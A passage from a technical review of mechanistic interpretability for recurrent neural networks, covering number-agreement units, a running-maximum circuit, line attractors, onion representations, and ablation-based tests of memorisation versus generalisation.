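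If "loves" directly follows its subject, the short-range units can supply the verb's number. If another noun comes between them, the short-range units switch to that noun's number, while the long-range unit still holds the number of "son". The network then usually gives "loves" the number of "son", which is why its accuracy is below chance rather than near it. Lakretz and colleagues had predicted this failure from the small number of long-range units, and its occurrence is good evidence that those units work as described.

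The researchers gave the same types of sentences to 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. The words appeared one at a time, every half second, and the students had to report any violation. Each student saw 540 sentences: a third were correct, a third had the wrong number on one verb, and a third had other features to disguise the study's purpose.

The students also made few errors on successive sentences. In nested sentences with two subjects of different number, they missed more violations on the inner verb than on the outer one, as expected from the networks' errors. But unlike the networks, they did not do significantly worse when the inner verb was further from its subject. They stayed above chance even in the hardest case, though only just (p = 0.028). The tasks differed, since the students judged a verb they had already seen while the network had to predict it.

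A shortage of training text doesn't easily explain the difference. The networks trained on about 80 million words, whereas a child hears fewer than 30 million in the first three years. Long nested sentences are rare both in Wikipedia and in what people hear. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network has no recursive procedure, meaning one that treats an inner clause in the same way as the outer one. They also allow that the difference between networks and people may be one of degree, since people can handle two long dependencies at once but fail at three.

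These results support an account between a full grammatical rule and a simple shortcut. Agreement with the first noun doesn't explain the successive sentences, where the network drops the first subject after its verb and correctly uses the second, and agreement with the last noun fails whenever there is an attractor. A full rule would make every verb agree with its own subject, but the network systematically breaks that rule on the inner verb of a long nested sentence. This behaviour is what one would expect from a long-range memory that is controlled by sentence structure and has room for one subject, plus a short-range memory of the latest noun.

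The network may still know the general rule but lack the memory to apply it twice. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, tested a version of this idea by training networks on an artificial language in which nested sentences were common. The language had only noun-like, verb-like and filler words, and the fillers could make a sentence longer without adding levels of nesting. An LSTM trained this way could track several subjects at once. One of its units carried the grammatical number of several nouns, and silencing that unit brought accuracy near or below chance on some verbs at every depth from two to five.

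So an LSTM can hold more than one subject in memory if its training requires it. However, none of the six types of recurrent network tested reliably extended agreement to sentences with more levels of nesting than its training data contained. This included networks with a built-in stack, a form of memory well suited to nesting because it returns the most recently stored item first. All six types did generalise to longer distances between a subject and its verb.

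## How a network holds state over time

Ablation can show that a network depends on a hidden unit, but not what the unit stores. Lakretz and colleagues worked out what the two grammatical-number units store by plotting their gates and examining their readout weights. This approach works for other networks in which one or two units hold a variable on their own. But some networks spread a variable across all their units, and others keep several items in the same units at different magnitudes. Ranking the units of such networks reveals little about what they store, even if every score is correct.

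### From an important unit to its contents

Interpreting a unit usually starts with plotting its value over time. A value that jumps at one kind of input and then stays flat suggests a stored fact, a steady climb suggests a count, and a spike that fades after a step or two suggests a response to the current input. Most plots fit several descriptions, though. For example, a unit that rises whenever a large number comes in could hold the sum of the inputs, their maximum or a recent average.

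To tell whether a unit stores a running sum or a running maximum, the analyst can change one input, rerun the sequence and record how much the unit changes at each later step. If the inputs are 1, 3 and 2, raising the first to 2 raises the sum by 1 but leaves the maximum at 3. Raising it to 4 raises the sum by 3 and the maximum by 1. The changes at later steps also show how long the unit keeps information about that input.

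The weights help explain how the unit holds its value. In a simple recurrent network, the incoming weights show which inputs move the unit, and the recurrent weights show how it depends on the previous state, including its own previous value. If nothing else feeds the unit, a weight of 1 on its previous value preserves that value, while a weight of 0.5 halves it at every step. In an LSTM, the forget gate controls how much of the previous value is kept, so the analyst also has to examine the weights that feed the gates.

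Finally, the analyst writes the description as a formula and uses it to predict the unit's value on new sequences. Two descriptions can agree on nearly all typical inputs, so the most useful test sequences are those where their predictions differ.

### Two units that keep a running maximum

The 16-unit network in *AlgZoo* has a circuit small enough to work through by hand. The network reads ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and gives the position of the second-largest, with an accuracy of 95.3%. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. After rescaling the units, ARC found weights close to 0, 1 and −1, which give these updates for an input $x$:

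$$u_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2+u_4),\qquad u_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-u_2-u_4)$$

The symbols $u_2$ and $u_4$ are the old values, and the primes mark the new ones. Both units start at zero. The inputs 1, 3 and 2 give:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The sum is the largest input so far. To see why this always holds, write $s$ for the old sum, $u_2+u_4$. ReLU never gives a negative value, so $s$ is at least zero and the new value of unit 2 is simply $s$. The new value of unit 4 is $x-s$ if the input exceeds $s$, and zero otherwise. Adding the two gives

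$$s' = s+\max(0,\,x-s)=\max(s,x)$$

At every step, units 2 and 4 together keep the larger of their previous sum and the new input. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest input, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

When $x$ is less than $s$, the ReLU sets unit 4 to zero, and unit 2 keeps the old maximum. With the recurrent weights alone, unit 4 would become $x-s$ even when this is negative, so the new sum would always be $x$ and the pair would remember only the latest input.

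A plot of unit 2 could also mislead an analyst, because it looks like a running maximum that arrives one step late. If unit 2 held the full maximum, it would end at 5 after inputs of 1, 2 and 5. It ends at 2, as the formula predicts, and unit 4 holds the other 3. The pair also does not hold the largest input when every input is negative. After −1, −3 and −2, for example, both units are at zero, although the largest input was −1. All ten inputs are negative in about one sequence in a thousand.

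Three more units build on this pair:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_7' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2+u_4-x)\\
u_6' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2-x)\\
u_1' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2+u_4+u_6-u_7-x)
\end{aligned}
$$

Unit 7 holds how far the latest input falls below the maximum. Unit 6 makes the same comparison using only unit 2, which is one step behind, so its maximum leaves out the input just before the latest. Unit 1 leaves out the input before that one.

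After the inputs 1, 3 and 2, units 7, 6 and 1 hold the values 1, 0 and 1. Adding the latest input, 2, to each gives 3, the maximum of all the inputs; 2, the maximum without the 3; and 3, the maximum without the 1. Leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest input. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units, which computes the maximum with each of the ten inputs left out and reaches 99% accuracy.

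### What ARC could not explain

These formulas cover only five of the sixteen units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the network it built by hand. The formulas also round the weights, which causes larger errors for more complex units.

ARC's standard for an explanation is that it should let an analyst calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, with no more error than testing the network on random inputs would give for the same amount of computation. ARC met this standard easily for its trained two-unit network and roughly met it for a network with four hidden units and 32 weights. It has not met the standard for the 16-unit network and offers that problem as a public challenge. An analyst can know what unit 2 stores without meeting the standard, but knowing what five units store does not explain the network's 95.3% accuracy.

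Martin Keane analyzed the network in a series of forum comments, which have not been peer reviewed. He describes his account as incomplete and partly "hand waving". He reports that almost every ablation reduced accuracy dramatically, but he gives no figures for individual units. He agrees with ARC that unit 7 compares the input with the running maximum. When he set every input except the largest two to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that interference from the other eight inputs causes the network's errors.

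Keane also describes a pattern across the whole hidden state, which moves along a spiral as steps pass. The readout converts the state's angle into a position in the sequence. A shift about a quarter of the size separates sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. For a fixed pattern of active ReLUs, the network reduces to a single matrix, which he analysed. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the output scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87–93% when it comes second.

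If the ablation result holds up, the network depends on nearly all of its units, so an analyst could not have found the running maximum by looking for the units that matter to performance. Units 2 and 4 stand out because their weights nearly isolate them from the other units. A unit that is easy to describe is not necessarily dominant, and in this network the position of the answer seems to depend on a pattern across many units.

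### A line of states in sentiment networks

There is much better evidence for such a pattern in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The account of these networks rests on the idea of a fixed point, a hidden state that the network leaves unchanged when the input is zero:

$$h^* = F(h^*,\,0)$$

If the recurrent update $F$ halves a unit's value at every step, the unit's only fixed point is zero, so it eventually loses whatever it stored. If $F$ leaves the value unchanged, every number is a fixed point, so the unit can store any of them.

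A line attractor is a line of fixed points that draws in nearby states. Suppose a network has two units and each update replaces both values with their average. The state (3, 1) becomes (2, 2) and stays there. Any state with two equal values is a fixed point, so the network keeps the average of the units but loses their difference. A line attractor in a network with hundreds of units likewise stores one number as a position along the line, while movements in other directions decay.

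Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for line attractors in four types of network: the simple recurrent network, the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN. They trained each type on IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and analysed the best network for each combination of type and dataset.

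The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Plots of its individual units looked uninterpretable, but across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden state, far more than in untrained networks. When the researchers started the network from a typical state and gave it no further input, its hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They also searched for states that barely changed under a zero input and found about 500. These lay close to a single curve, which ran in nearly the same direction as the readout weights.

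To measure how long the network remembers a word, they approximated the update near each fixed point with a linear one:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1}+J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

The vector $\Delta h_t$ is the distance from the fixed point. The matrices $J_{\text{rec}}$ and $J_{\text{inp}}$ hold the gradients of the new state with respect to the old state and the input. Some directions, the eigenvectors of $J_{\text{rec}}$, keep their orientation, and the update only multiplies movement along them by a factor $\lambda$. After $k$ more words, the effect of an earlier word in that direction has shrunk by $\lambda^k$. The time constant

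$$\tau=\left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

gives the number of words after which about 37% of the effect remains. It is 1.4 words for $\lambda=0.5$, about 100 for $\lambda=0.99$ and about 1,000 for $\lambda=0.999$.

The slowest direction has a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two have time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by its end the slowest direction retains 84% of the first word's effect, while a direction with a time constant of 100 retains only 17%. Most other directions decay much faster. The slowest direction also runs along the line of fixed points. Positive words such as "amazing" push the state one way along this line, negative words such as "horrible" push it the other way, and neutral words barely move it. The network effectively keeps a running total of positive and negative words.

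The linear version predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. Over many steps, these errors added up and its classifications became much worse than the network's. The linear version therefore describes how the network behaves near each fixed point but can't replace the network. A linear network trained from the start had an accuracy only about 3% below the LSTM's, so linear updates are nearly enough for the task, and the poor classifications come from errors in the approximation.

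Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same mechanism across network types and datasets, although the simple network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. They suspect that the gated networks also have some way to handle phrases such as "not bad", because these networks did better than a classifier that ignores word order:

| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
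| Word counts only | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Simple RNN | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

That argument works only for Yelp. On IMDB, the simple classifier beat all four networks, and on SST its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the GRU's and the LSTM's. A running total of positive and negative words could account for most of what these networks do on those two datasets.

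### How a line attractor misleads a ranking of units

Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not ablate single units, but a made-up network shows what would happen if they did. Suppose 100 units all hold the same value, $z/10$, where $z$ is the position along the line. The readout multiplies each unit by 0.1 and adds the results, so the score is $z$. Each unit contributes 1% of the score, which makes the top share 0.01 and the effective number of units 100. The network therefore appears to have no simple structure, even though the single number $z$ explains everything it stores.

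The same network could hold $z$ in one unit and leave the other 99 at zero. It would store and output the same thing, but the top share would be 1. The ranking therefore measures whether the line runs along one unit's axis, not how simple the memory is.

Ablation gives contradictory results here. Silencing one unit just before the readout lowers the score by 1%, so no unit seems to matter. Suppose each update computes the position along the line from the old state and sets every unit to one tenth of it. Silencing one unit at every step then removes 1% of the stored value each time, so after 175 steps only $0.99^{175}$, or 17%, of the first word's effect remains. This holds for any unit, so all 100 seem important for remembering early words.

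Training a classifier on one unit would not help either, because each unit is proportional to $z$ and so predicts the sentiment as well as all 100 together. A line that runs partly along many units would produce the pattern that Donnelly and Roegiest found in the network with the sentiment unit, where a few other units predicted sentiment about as well and removing the sentiment unit barely reduced performance. Their results are what one would expect from a line attractor, but they do not establish that the network has one.

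Individual units can also turn on and off while the memory persists. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) reports four distinct mechanisms among thousands of networks trained on a short-term memory task. In a common one, the state drifts slowly along a stable curve instead of stopping at a fixed point, and single units are active for only part of the waiting period. A plot of one such unit would suggest that the network had forgotten the information, even though other units still held it.

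### Size instead of direction

A line attractor stores a variable along its own direction in the hidden state, even if that direction doesn't align with any single unit. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes a different code, in which several items share the same directions and differ only in magnitude.

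In one experiment, GRUs were trained to repeat a sequence of up to nine symbols, each drawn at random from a set of 30. After a start signal, the network produces the symbols in order, and each symbol it produces becomes its next input. The smallest network, with 48 hidden units, repeated 95% of sequences without error. A network with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated essentially all of them.

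The proposed code works a bit like the digits of a decimal number. The number 3.14 holds three digits in a single value because each has a different scale. Someone can read off the 3, subtract it and find the 1 in the largest remaining place. In the GRU, each symbol has its own vector $e$, and the state is a sum in which later symbols have smaller scales:

$$h \approx s_1\,e(\text{first symbol})+s_2\,e(\text{second symbol})+\dots,\qquad s_1>s_2>\dots$$

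Suppose the symbol a has the vector (1, 0), b has (0, 1), and the network scales the first symbol in a sequence by 1 and the second by 0.1. The sequence "ab" gives the state (1, 0.1), while "ba" gives (0.1, 1). For "ab", the readout picks a because its part of the state is larger. The network then receives a as input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.1), so the next output is b. Csordás and colleagues call such states "onion representations" because the network has to remove each layer to reach the next.

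Each test changes the hidden state after the last input and checks whether the network repeats the altered sequence. Two of the tests assume that the hidden state stores each position, or each pair of neighbouring symbols, in its own directions. They use a learned rotation to turn the hidden state to new axes and a learned assignment to give each axis to one position or pair, then swap in the values from another sequence. The onion test subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new symbol's, both multiplied by the learned scale for that position.

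| Success (%) by number of hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair of symbols | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion test works. Its success rate falls to 21% if the scales can't shrink exponentially with position, so the shrinking matters. The paper's introduction counts the 128-unit network among those with separate directions for each position, but its 1% success rate does not support this.

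The onion test also succeeds on large networks that have separate directions for each position. A successful intervention therefore shows that a description is good enough to control the network, but it doesn't rule out other descriptions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the test succeeds because the gates close as the sequence goes on in networks of every size. In the 1,024-unit network, different units' gates shut sharply at different positions, so different groups of units hold different symbols, whereas in the 64-unit network all the gates close gradually and together.

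The small networks may use the onion code because they lack space. Giving each of 30 symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, and a 64-unit network has only 64 dimensions. The onion code needs just 30 directions, one for each symbol.

A ranking of units can work for the large network but not for the small one. In the two-unit example, unit 1 holds its part of every symbol in every position, but ablating it suggests different roles for "ab" and "ba". For "ab", zeroing unit 1 leaves the state (0, 0.1). The network then outputs b first, so unit 1 seems to hold the first symbol. For "ba", zeroing unit 1 leaves (0, 1). The first output is still right but the second is lost, so unit 1 seems to hold the second symbol. Attribution at the first output step would also give the later symbols almost no credit, because their scales are so small.

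The standard way to look for information in a hidden state is to train a classifier to read it out. That also failed here, since neither a linear classifier nor a small neural network could recover the whole sequence at once from a 64-unit GRU. But a decoder designed to remove one layer at a time was 98% accurate, so a network may hold a variable in a form that a linear classifier can't find.

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) suggests that the onion account is too simple for at least one related task. In a network trained to repeat words, each speech sound's contribution to the state shrank at later positions, as the account predicts, but its direction also changed, which shouldn't happen in an onion code. A "spiral" model, in which each position shrinks and rotates the contribution, fitted better than the onion model or a model with separate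 directions for each position. Rotation makes a ranking of units even less stable, because a unit that carries most of a sound at one position may carry little of it at the next.

### Tools that do not assume one unit per function

The learned rotation comes from distributed alignment search. The analyst proposes a variable that the network might hold, such as a count, and training finds the directions that behave like that variable. To test them, the analyst replaces the values along those directions with values from another sequence and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

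Suppose two units hold a count as their sum. One sequence gives (1, 2), a count of 3, and another gives (4, 1), a count of 5. To move the second count into the first state, the analyst changes the sum to 5 and keeps the difference between the units at −1, which gives (2, 3). If the sum is the count, the network should now behave as if it had counted to 5. Copying only the first unit would give (4, 2), with a sum of 6, which matches neither count.

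Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this method to GRUs and LSTMs trained to read 1 to 20 symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols. The training data had no number labels and left out 4, 9, 14 and 17. The networks held a single count that rose as they read and fell as they responded, reaching zero when it was time to stop. This description fit groups of directions rather than individual units. They also found that, with small changes to the task, the match could be very close, only approximate or completely absent. In some cases where a rotation failed, a more flexible linear map worked.

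A suitable change of axes can also make an unreadable state readable when plotted. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) demonstrates this on a network that repeats its inputs over and over. The original units mix the stored inputs together, but projecting the state onto the directions in which the network stores each input shows them separately at every step.

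*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) keeps the original units but scores them in groups. Its method looks for information relays, which are units that carry information from the input to the answer. It scores a group of units $R$ by measuring the information that the input, the answer and the group share, excluding any that is also available from the remaining units. A network with 12 hidden units has 4,096 possible groups, so the method starts with all 12 units and repeatedly removes the one whose removal loses the least information.

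This procedure handles some shared codes well, but it can divide credit unevenly between duplicates. If two units hold the same bit, removing the first loses no information, because the second still holds it. Removing the second then loses the full bit, so that unit gets all the credit only because it was removed last.

Hintze and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on two small tasks. In one, the network had to remember three bits. In the other, it watched a moving block and reported its size, direction and brightness. The networks had to answer after a delay, which was fixed at between one and five steps for some networks and varied at random for others. They trained 20 networks for each condition, and all of them reached at least 98% accuracy.

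Zeroing the units that relayed one fact harmed the network's recall of that fact more than its recall of the others, which supports the method. But the networks usually spread each fact over several units, and many units carried more than one fact. For example, a unit's sign could encode brightness and its magnitude the block's size, so that −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1 stand for the four combinations. An analyst who assumed this unit stored only one fact would miss the other.

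The relays also changed over time in some networks. In GRUs and LSTMs, a fact moved between units for about three steps after it arrived, then mostly stayed put. In simple recurrent networks trained with a fixed delay, it kept moving, so an accurate ranking of units at step 5 could be wrong for step 6. Hintze and colleagues attribute this drift to the architecture, but their results suggest that training matters too, because simple networks trained with random delays kept facts in place much as the gated networks did. A network that always answers at the same step only needs the fact to be in the right units at that step.

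### How far back influence reaches

To find out how far back influence reaches, an analyst can ignore the hidden units altogether and use Madsen's measure, the size of the gradient:

$$C(s,t)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_s}\right\rVert$$

Here $x_s$ is the input at step $s$ and $S_t$ is the correct answer's score at step $t$. The measure works the same way whether one unit or a thousand carry the information.

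How an input's influence changes over time depends on the kind of memory. Near a line attractor, the gradient is multiplied by $\lambda < 1$ at each step, so influence fades smoothly with distance. In the running-maximum circuit, the gradient of the stored maximum is 1 with respect to the largest input so far and 0 with respect to every other input, however long ago they came. After the inputs 1, 3 and 2, for example, only the 3 influences the maximum. Average influence by distance would therefore describe the line attractor well but the running maximum poorly.

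Madsen used the measure to compare a GRU, an LSTM and a nested LSTM on a task in which the network predicts a whole word from its first few letters and the text before it. A nested LSTM replaces the addition in the cell update with a second LSTM inside the first, which is meant to give it a longer memory. It did worst in this comparison, with an accuracy of 47.1%, more than four percentage points below the GRU and the LSTM, which were almost level. Given only the first two letters of "learning", it made almost no use of the earlier text and suggested common words beginning with "l". The GRU and the LSTM suggested "learning", and the GRU's prediction depended more strongly on the earlier word "advanced" than the LSTM's did.

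When "grammar" appeared for the second time in a passage, the GRU predicted it from one letter, while the other two networks needed at least four. Madsen then measured accuracy by the number of letters already known. The GRU did better when the prediction depended on earlier words, and the LSTM did better when it could rely on the letters of the word itself. These differences nearly cancel, so the overall accuracies are close.

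This is weak evidence about the three designs in general, because Madsen compared only one network of each type on one dataset. He warns that the results probably depend on the training settings and the task. The nested LSTM also had one layer of 600 units while the others had two, so its design may not explain why it made so little use of earlier words.

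## Telling memorisation from generalisation

Knowing what a unit stores, and for how long, does not tell us whether it serves a rule or a memorised training example. Image networks that memorise their training data are known to depend more on single units. This does not show that dominance is a sign of memorisation, because the finding concerns how many units a network can lose, which is different from whether one unit dominates.

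### Networks trained on shuffled labels

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) forced networks to memorise by shuffling the labels of some training images. No rule links a shuffled label to its image, so a network can get the label right only by memorising it. They varied the fraction of shuffled labels from network to network, and all the networks reached about 100% training accuracy.

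The study covered three architectures, none of them recurrent. The first was a plain network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). The others were an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order by setting them to zero, and recorded training accuracy as they removed more. They repeated this with ten random orders. In the two convolutional networks, they treated each feature map (the activations of one filter across the image) as a unit, and removed maps only from the last three layers.

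Accuracy fell sooner in networks trained on shuffled labels, although shuffling a larger fraction did not always make it fall sooner still. Adding random noise to every unit at once had a similar effect on the two smaller networks. The weakness was therefore not limited to the directions of individual units, which is why the title refers to "single directions" rather than units.

A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. The networks shared the same architecture and training data but differed in starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst.

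They then tried using the area under the removal curve to choose between networks without any test data. A larger area means accuracy stays high as more units are removed. Across 192 networks with 96 different training settings, the area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was the best of the 48 in only 13% of draws but among the best five in 83%. On MNIST, the area began to shrink when test loss stopped following training loss.

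### What the removal curve measures

Morcos and colleagues explain their result in terms of capacity. A network that stores thousands of unrelated labels needs more of its units than one that has learned a pattern, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be necessary. Needing many units does not imply that one unit will account for most of the score.

A made-up example separates the two. Take three large networks that choose among ten answers, so guessing gives 10%. Each scores 100% when intact and drops to guessing when it loses what it needs. The table gives the average accuracy over many random orders of removal:

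| What the network needs | 10% of units removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular unit | 91% | 55% | 19% |
| All of ten particular units | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of ten identical units | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The first network has the most extreme dominant unit possible, but its curve lies between the other two. The network that needs ten units has the steepest curve. Randomly removing 10% of the units spares a single essential unit 90% of the time, but spares all ten essential units only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A steep random-order curve is therefore evidence that a network needs many units and has few spares. To find a dominant unit, the analyst has to remove units in order of their scores and look for a large drop after the first removal.

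The replacement value affects these curves too. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting feature maps to their means did more damage than setting them to zero, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2. A likely reason is that ReLU makes zero a common value, while a map that is usually off and occasionally strong may rarely be near its mean. Neither result shows which replacement would do less damage in an LSTM.

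### Dropout, batch normalisation and selective units

Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, does not remove the difference between memorising and generalising networks. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout of 10%, 20% and 30%. All of them tolerated the removal of units up to about the fraction used in training. Beyond that, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on correct labels. A memorising network can withstand dropout by keeping just enough copies of what it stores, and training gives it no incentive to keep more.

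Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of examples, had a more consistent effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it withstood removals at every stage much better than those trained without it. An analyst comparing two networks therefore has to keep these training settings the same, since a difference in the curves could otherwise come from normalisation rather than memorisation.

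The study also examined units that respond to one class of image. It measured class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation over all the others. A unit with means of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that is equally active for every class has a selectivity of 0.

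Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the MNIST networks, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Selective maps were not more important in the ImageNet network either. Mutual information, which also captures small amounts of information about many classes, was no better a guide. Batch normalisation lowered selectivity while making the networks more robust.

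Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, which goes further than their evidence. Their networks still worked with less selectivity, but this does not show that a selective unit makes any particular network worse. They also measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as bracket depth.

### The nearest recurrent evidence

No one seems to have published a repeat of the shuffled-label experiment on recurrent networks. The closest experiment is an ablation test in *Slower is Better* (2021), though it concerns retention rather than memorised training examples. It compares a standard LSTM with pLSTM, a variant designed to lose information more slowly, on a task that requires holding information for 200 or 500 steps. Each network had 128 units, and the test removed 100 of them at random, five at a time.

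Accuracy fell more slowly in pLSTM, where a small subset of units held the information for the whole period. Removing that subset first made accuracy fall faster than removing random units. At 200 steps, an LSTM initialised for long delays was more fragile than the other two networks, which *Slower is Better* attributes to a more distributed code. Here, the more concentrated code was more robust to random removal, as the made-up networks above would suggest, and a steep curve pointed to a code spread over many units.

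Capacity is not a reliable sign of memorisation either, although a larger LSTM has more room to memorise. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) trained LSTMs of different sizes on strings of 1 to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones. More hidden units made training faster and more stable, but did not necessarily improve generalisation.

### A unit that counts parentheses

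Bracket matching is a good test because a rule and a list of learned cases give the same answers on shallow strings but different answers on deep ones. A network could keep a separate state for each depth it met in training, and would then fail at the first new depth. It could instead keep a count that goes up at "(" and down at ")", which would work at any depth.

In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) studied LSTMs that judge whether the parentheses in a string of letters are balanced. The training strings had nesting depths from 1 to 5, while the test strings went as deep as 20.

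They suspected that LSTMs generalise badly because they keep too much in the hidden state $h_t$, so they restricted it. After the usual LSTM update produces a vector $u_t$, their version compares it with $k$ learned vectors $s_1,\dots,s_k$, called centroids, and replaces it with a mixture of them:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(u_t\cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(u_t\cdot s_j/\tau)},\qquad h_t=\sum_i\alpha_i s_i$$

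The temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the mixture weights the closest match. Suppose there are two centroids, $\tau$ is 1 and the products $u_t\cdot s_i$ are 3 and 0. The weights are then 0.953 and 0.047. If the first product rises to 3.1, they become 0.957 and 0.043, so the hidden state hardly changes. The network therefore can't easily keep a count in small changes of $h_t$, and the cell state is the natural place for it. A second version adds peephole connections from the cell state to the gates.

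Wang and colleagues plotted the states and gates of two ten-unit networks as they read the same string. In the state-regularised network with peepholes, one cell-state unit clearly followed the number of open parentheses, and the gates were almost fully open or shut. The hidden state switched between two patterns, one for accepting the string and one for rejecting it. The ordinary LSTM also had units that followed the count, mostly in the hidden state and less clearly in the cell state. Its gates were only partly open or shut, and its values drifted as it read the string.

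The table gives accuracy in the main experiment, which used larger and smaller training sets of 22,286 and 1,008 strings:

| Accuracy (%) on test strings | LSTM, large set | State-regularised, large set | With peepholes, large set | LSTM, small set | With peepholes, small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, up to 200 characters | 99.8 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 98.5 |
| Depth 10, up to 200 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 99.6 | 59.1 | 86.2 |
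| Depth 10–20, up to 100 | 66.6 | 74.5 | 99.9 | 52.8 | 81.1 |
| Depth 10–20, up to 200 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 99.7 | 52.1 | 80.4 |
| Depth 20, up to 1,000 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 98.0 | 48.1 | 62.0 |

"With peepholes" means state regularisation and peepholes together. This combination almost learned the general rule from the large training set, but not from the small one. State regularisation alone performed much worse. Wang and colleagues say that both versions extrapolate better than the LSTM, but when trained on the large set, the version without peepholes did worse than the LSTM on three of the six groups of test strings, including one that the table omits.

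The parentheses experiment didn't include an LSTM with peepholes but without state regularisation, so we can't tell from it whether the improvement came from the peepholes, the regularisation or both. The palindrome experiment did include this model. On strings of up to 100 letters, accuracy was 68.8% for the LSTM, 71.6% with peepholes, 72.0% with state regularisation and 89.5% with both. Each helped a little on its own, but most of the gain came from combining them.

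Drift could explain some failures. If every letter between the parentheses adds 0.01 to a stored count, the error is 0.2 after 20 letters, too small to matter, but after 100 letters it is 1, the equivalent of a whole parenthesis. A network could therefore pass every short test and fail on long strings. Wang and colleagues write that solutions with less drift generalise better, but they cite earlier work for this and show drift only in plots. They did not measure drift across many networks and compare it with accuracy.

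Their accuracy figures also suggest that drift was not the ordinary LSTM's main problem. At depth 5, it was almost perfect on strings of up to 200 characters. On deeper strings, doubling the maximum length from 100 to 200 barely changed its accuracy. Depth reduced accuracy far more than length did, as one would expect if the LSTM kept the count in a hidden unit limited to values between −1 and 1. Suppose each open parenthesis adds 0.2 before the tanh. Going from depth 4 to 5 raises the unit's value from 0.664 to 0.762, which is easy to detect. Going from depth 19 to 20 still raises it, but only from 0.9990 to 0.9993, which is too little for the rest of the network to distinguish the two depths.

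In both plotted networks, a unit tracks the right variable on a short string, even though this type of LSTM fails at greater depths. The nested-agreement LSTMs of Lakretz and colleagues also handled longer sentences but not deeper ones. Testing only on longer sequences would have made both kinds of network look more general than they are.

### Tracing memorised examples to neurons

Studies of other architectures have looked for memorisation inside networks more directly. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained a nine-layer residual network until it fitted them. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they searched for neurons (here, whole channels of a convolutional layer) whose removal would change the prediction. Each step removed the neuron that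 most affected the chosen image while doing little harm to a random batch of others.

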